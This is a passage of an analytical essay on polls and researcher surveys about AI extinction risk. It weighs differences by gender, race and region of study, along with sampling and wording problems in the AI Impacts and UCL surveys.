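Questions about general concern over AI are a poor substitute for questions about extinction. Pew found large differences between countries on its question about concern and excitement, but American men and women also differ on that kind of question and hardly differ on extinction. A country where few people are nervous about AI could still have many who think it might end humanity. American and British polls also can't show how people see the danger in China and India, which have more than a third of the world's population.

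### Whether groups rank the dangers differently

The distortion claim is true only if groups rank dangers differently. The August 2025 YouGov poll partly tests this, because its respondents had to choose among causes of extinction. Nuclear war came first in every group. AI came fifth among men and among white and Hispanic respondents, fourth among Black respondents, and joint fourth among women.

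The groups did disagree about other threats. Black respondents were much more likely than white respondents to choose a pandemic (39% against 25%), and men were more likely than women to choose an asteroid (27% against 17%). Chance would not easily explain either gap. So the poll could detect differences in how groups rank dangers, but it found little difference over AI.

However, the critics are mainly concerned with how AI harms rank against each other, such as discrimination compared with loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked a question closer to theirs, making people choose between two harms, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The mostly male and Western experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues had similar concerns, picking weapons and cyberattacks most often.

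Quinnipiac's release gives these results for the country as a whole, but they still limit how far men and women can disagree. Misuse by humans led autonomous agents by 19 points. If men and women each made up half the sample and were equally likely to give an answer, one sex could put autonomous agents first only if the other favoured misuse by more than 38 points. That would mean a gender gap of at least 19 points on each answer, almost twice the gap Pew found in general concern. The same reasoning doesn't work for race, because a small racial group could reverse the order without changing the national result much.

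AIPI's policy questions suggest that men and women may differ more over how to respond to AI than over how dangerous it is. Given a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men chose the ban, but 21% of both chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety rules. Women narrowly preferred keeping new data centres out of their community to allowing them with rules on AI (43% to 40%), while men preferred to allow them (54% to 33%). AIPI didn't ask why, so the women may have been thinking of electricity bills or noise as much as of AI.

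Few of the voters who thought extinction likely in The Argument's poll also made AI a top issue. They were 27% of all voters, but a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both. In total, 6% of voters named AI, and roughly a third of them thought extinction likely, little more than the share among all voters. Most of them evidently had other reasons for giving AI high priority.

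Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think voters treat AI's dangers as theoretical until they see effects in their own lives. If they are right, a group that lost many jobs to AI could make AI a top issue without becoming more afraid of extinction.

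## Views of AI researchers by gender and region

Surveys of AI researchers come closer than public polls to testing whether a more diverse field would view AI risk differently. Researchers share much of their technical knowledge, so a gap in views between women and men, or between regions, is less likely to come from one group knowing more about AI.

The match is still imperfect, because most AI researchers don't specialise in risk. Surveys of risk specialists are too small to compare groups well. The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues included 71 women and, among those who gave a region, 17 people from Asia. Even a comparison of women and men would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

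### What AI authors expected in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about what they expect from advanced AI. In October 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

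These 2023 figures are still the latest. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* describes the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have appeared by late 2026. Opinions may well have changed since 2023. In the year before the 2023 survey, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts defines HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

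Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean 9%. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%.

Grace and colleagues used public information and their best guesses to record the gender, region and career details of 369 randomly chosen respondents. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link to forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive or how it would turn out. Women, however, generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

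That finding appears to rest on fewer than 40 women, because only about one in ten people sampled were women. With so few, the margin of error for a difference between the percentages of women and men giving a particular answer would be about 17 percentage points. Grace and colleagues don't say how large the difference was. The direction of the difference gives the critics some support, since it suggests that a field with more women would put less weight on extinction, though also less on AI bringing a golden age.

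About half of the survey's mostly male respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI bias that makes unjust situations worse ranked sixth, just ahead of a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues don't split these ratings by gender or region.

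### Region of study

Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other researchers did. They also gave a higher median probability when asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows these answers alongside the medians for HLMI's overall impact.

| Region of undergraduate study | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Extinction or similar (separate question) |
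|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

The Asian-educated researchers appeared twice as worried as the others on the extinction question, but on the question about overall impact they appeared just as worried about the worst outcome and more hopeful about the rest.

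The gap on extinction may be smaller than it looks. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. This happened in the sample as a whole, where each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question. On the most general version, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On a version that covered only extinction caused by a failure to control AI, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. The median was higher for the narrower event, which is the same kind of inconsistency that YouGov found among the public.

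Still, neither question's results suggest that only researchers educated in the West fear extinction. If the gap is real, concern about extinction would be slightly higher in a field with more researchers educated in Asia.

The survey groups researchers by the region where they studied, not by nationality or race, so an Asian American who studied at Stanford counts as North American. Its "Asia" category also combines countries whose publics view AI very differently, such as Japan and India.

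In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by contrast, participants who knew Chinese AI circles described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Some Europeans expressed similar doubts and contrasted them with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". The paper calls this evidence speculative, and the comments about China are secondhand accounts of colleagues' opinions. A researcher could also expect HLMI soon without expecting an explosion to follow.

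How much people had thought about the subject mattered almost as much as where they had studied. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median probability of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Thinking about AI risk may make people more worried, but worry may also lead people to think about it more.

One of the survey's tables shows a far larger effect, probably in error. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Their median would then have to be above 10%, but another table puts it at 5%. The January preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) has the same conflict. The column with the 71% also gives 41% for extremely good outcomes. The two tables would agree if these two figures were swapped by accident and "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%".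 The effect of thought would then be modest, at 41% against 34%. Only a recount of the survey's public data could confirm this.

### Who took part, and the survey's critics

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took part, so the results could be skewed if people with certain views were more likely to respond. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

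Women's lower participation can't have changed the overall results much. If women were 10% of respondents, they were about 15% of non-respondents. If women's average estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome were 5 points below men's, a survey that reached everyone would have produced an average only about 0.2 points lower. Having so few women among the respondents is a much bigger problem for comparing women with men.

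Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers who thought the survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected to having to assume that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

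Others pointed to the survey's backers, which include Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in the FAQ that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that much of the money went toward reducing bias by paying respondents $50 each.

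Grace and her colleagues also have good evidence that an influx of people worried about extinction didn't produce the 5% figure. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10% had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median probability of extinction was still 5% among people who had barely thought about those effects, few of whom can have joined out of concern about AI risk. This evidence doesn't answer the complaint about wording, because a leading question can influence people who have never thought about a subject at least as much as people who have.

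The choice of venues could be a bigger problem for comparisons between groups than leading questions are. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who specialise in discrimination and similar harms often publish there, so the survey may have missed many of the people most likely to share the critics' priorities.

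### What researchers say without prompting

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) avoided leading questions by asking an open one: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They found respondents through an online archive of research papers. Respondents who named a country worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). Women made up 18% of the sample.

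Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias came eighth, at 4.5%. O'Donovan and colleagues call the existential risk figure a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. It counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%) and from human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to as much as 8.4%. The team also counted bias separately from inequality (3.8%), and together these come to as much as 8.3%. Both totals could be lower, because some people may have mentioned more than one of these concerns. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the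 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and notes that more people worried about controlling advanced AI.

People who can give only one answer to an open question name what they think of first or fear most, while people given a list can choose every worry they recognise. Tech Brew (2025) reports that when the UCL team offered researchers a list of harms, 77% chose misinformation, nearly nine times the share who named it unprompted. The 3.4% is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers take extinction seriously, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

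The UCL sample may be less representative than the AI Impacts one. The UCL team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed responses from about 4% of the people it invited, the figure AI Impacts uses when criticising the study. The team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer.

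The team found a gender gap in concern about bias, which was the main worry of 8% of women and 4% of men. The margin of error for that difference is about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the team could compare women and men on dozens of worries. Women were also more likely to agree strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. The paper mentions no gender gap on existential risk.

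This is the most direct evidence so far that gender affects how AI researchers rank the dangers of AI. If women made up half the sample instead of 18%, and men and women each answered as they do now, the share of researchers naming bias would rise by about 1.3 percentage points. If the shares for other concerns stayed the same, bias would move from eighth place to fifth, still behind misuse, misinformation and jobs.

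Researchers' concerns differed more by their beliefs about the technology than by gender. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry most about hype (10% against 2%).

O'Donovan and colleagues don't split the open answers by region, but they found no substantial differences on any major issue between researchers based in Britain and the rest. The whole sample, which was 81% male, chose the same top three harms from a list as respondents to a 2023 survey of the British public: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Neither group was choosing between bias and extinction.

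### The gender gap among American experts

Women seem to be warier than men of AI in general, even among experts. In April 2025, Pew Research Center published surveys of 1,013 AI experts and of the American public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to eWeek. Among the public, the figures were 22% and 12%.

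Men were more likely than women to be positive about AI, by 27 points among experts and 10 points among the public. Even if only 100 of the experts were women, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap among experts. The two gaps are similar in relative terms, since men in both groups were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be positive. Female experts were more positive than men in the general public, so optimism differed more by expertise than by gender.

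This is further evidence that lack of knowledge explains little of women's wariness. Pew asked about AI's overall effect, so its results don't show that female experts fear extinction more. The AI Impacts survey found women less inclined than men to expect either extremely good or extremely bad outcomes, which fits with weaker optimism but not with greater fear of extinction.

Pew couldn't compare racial groups among the experts because too few Black and Hispanic experts responded, which McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025, *Appendix B*) attribute to the makeup of the field. The AI Impacts and UCL researchers don't report views by race either, so it is unknown whether Black, white, Hispanic and Asian researchers rank AI's dangers differently. Finding out would probably require a survey that recruited extra Black and Hispanic researchers, as Pew did with Asian adults in its 2026 poll of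 the public.
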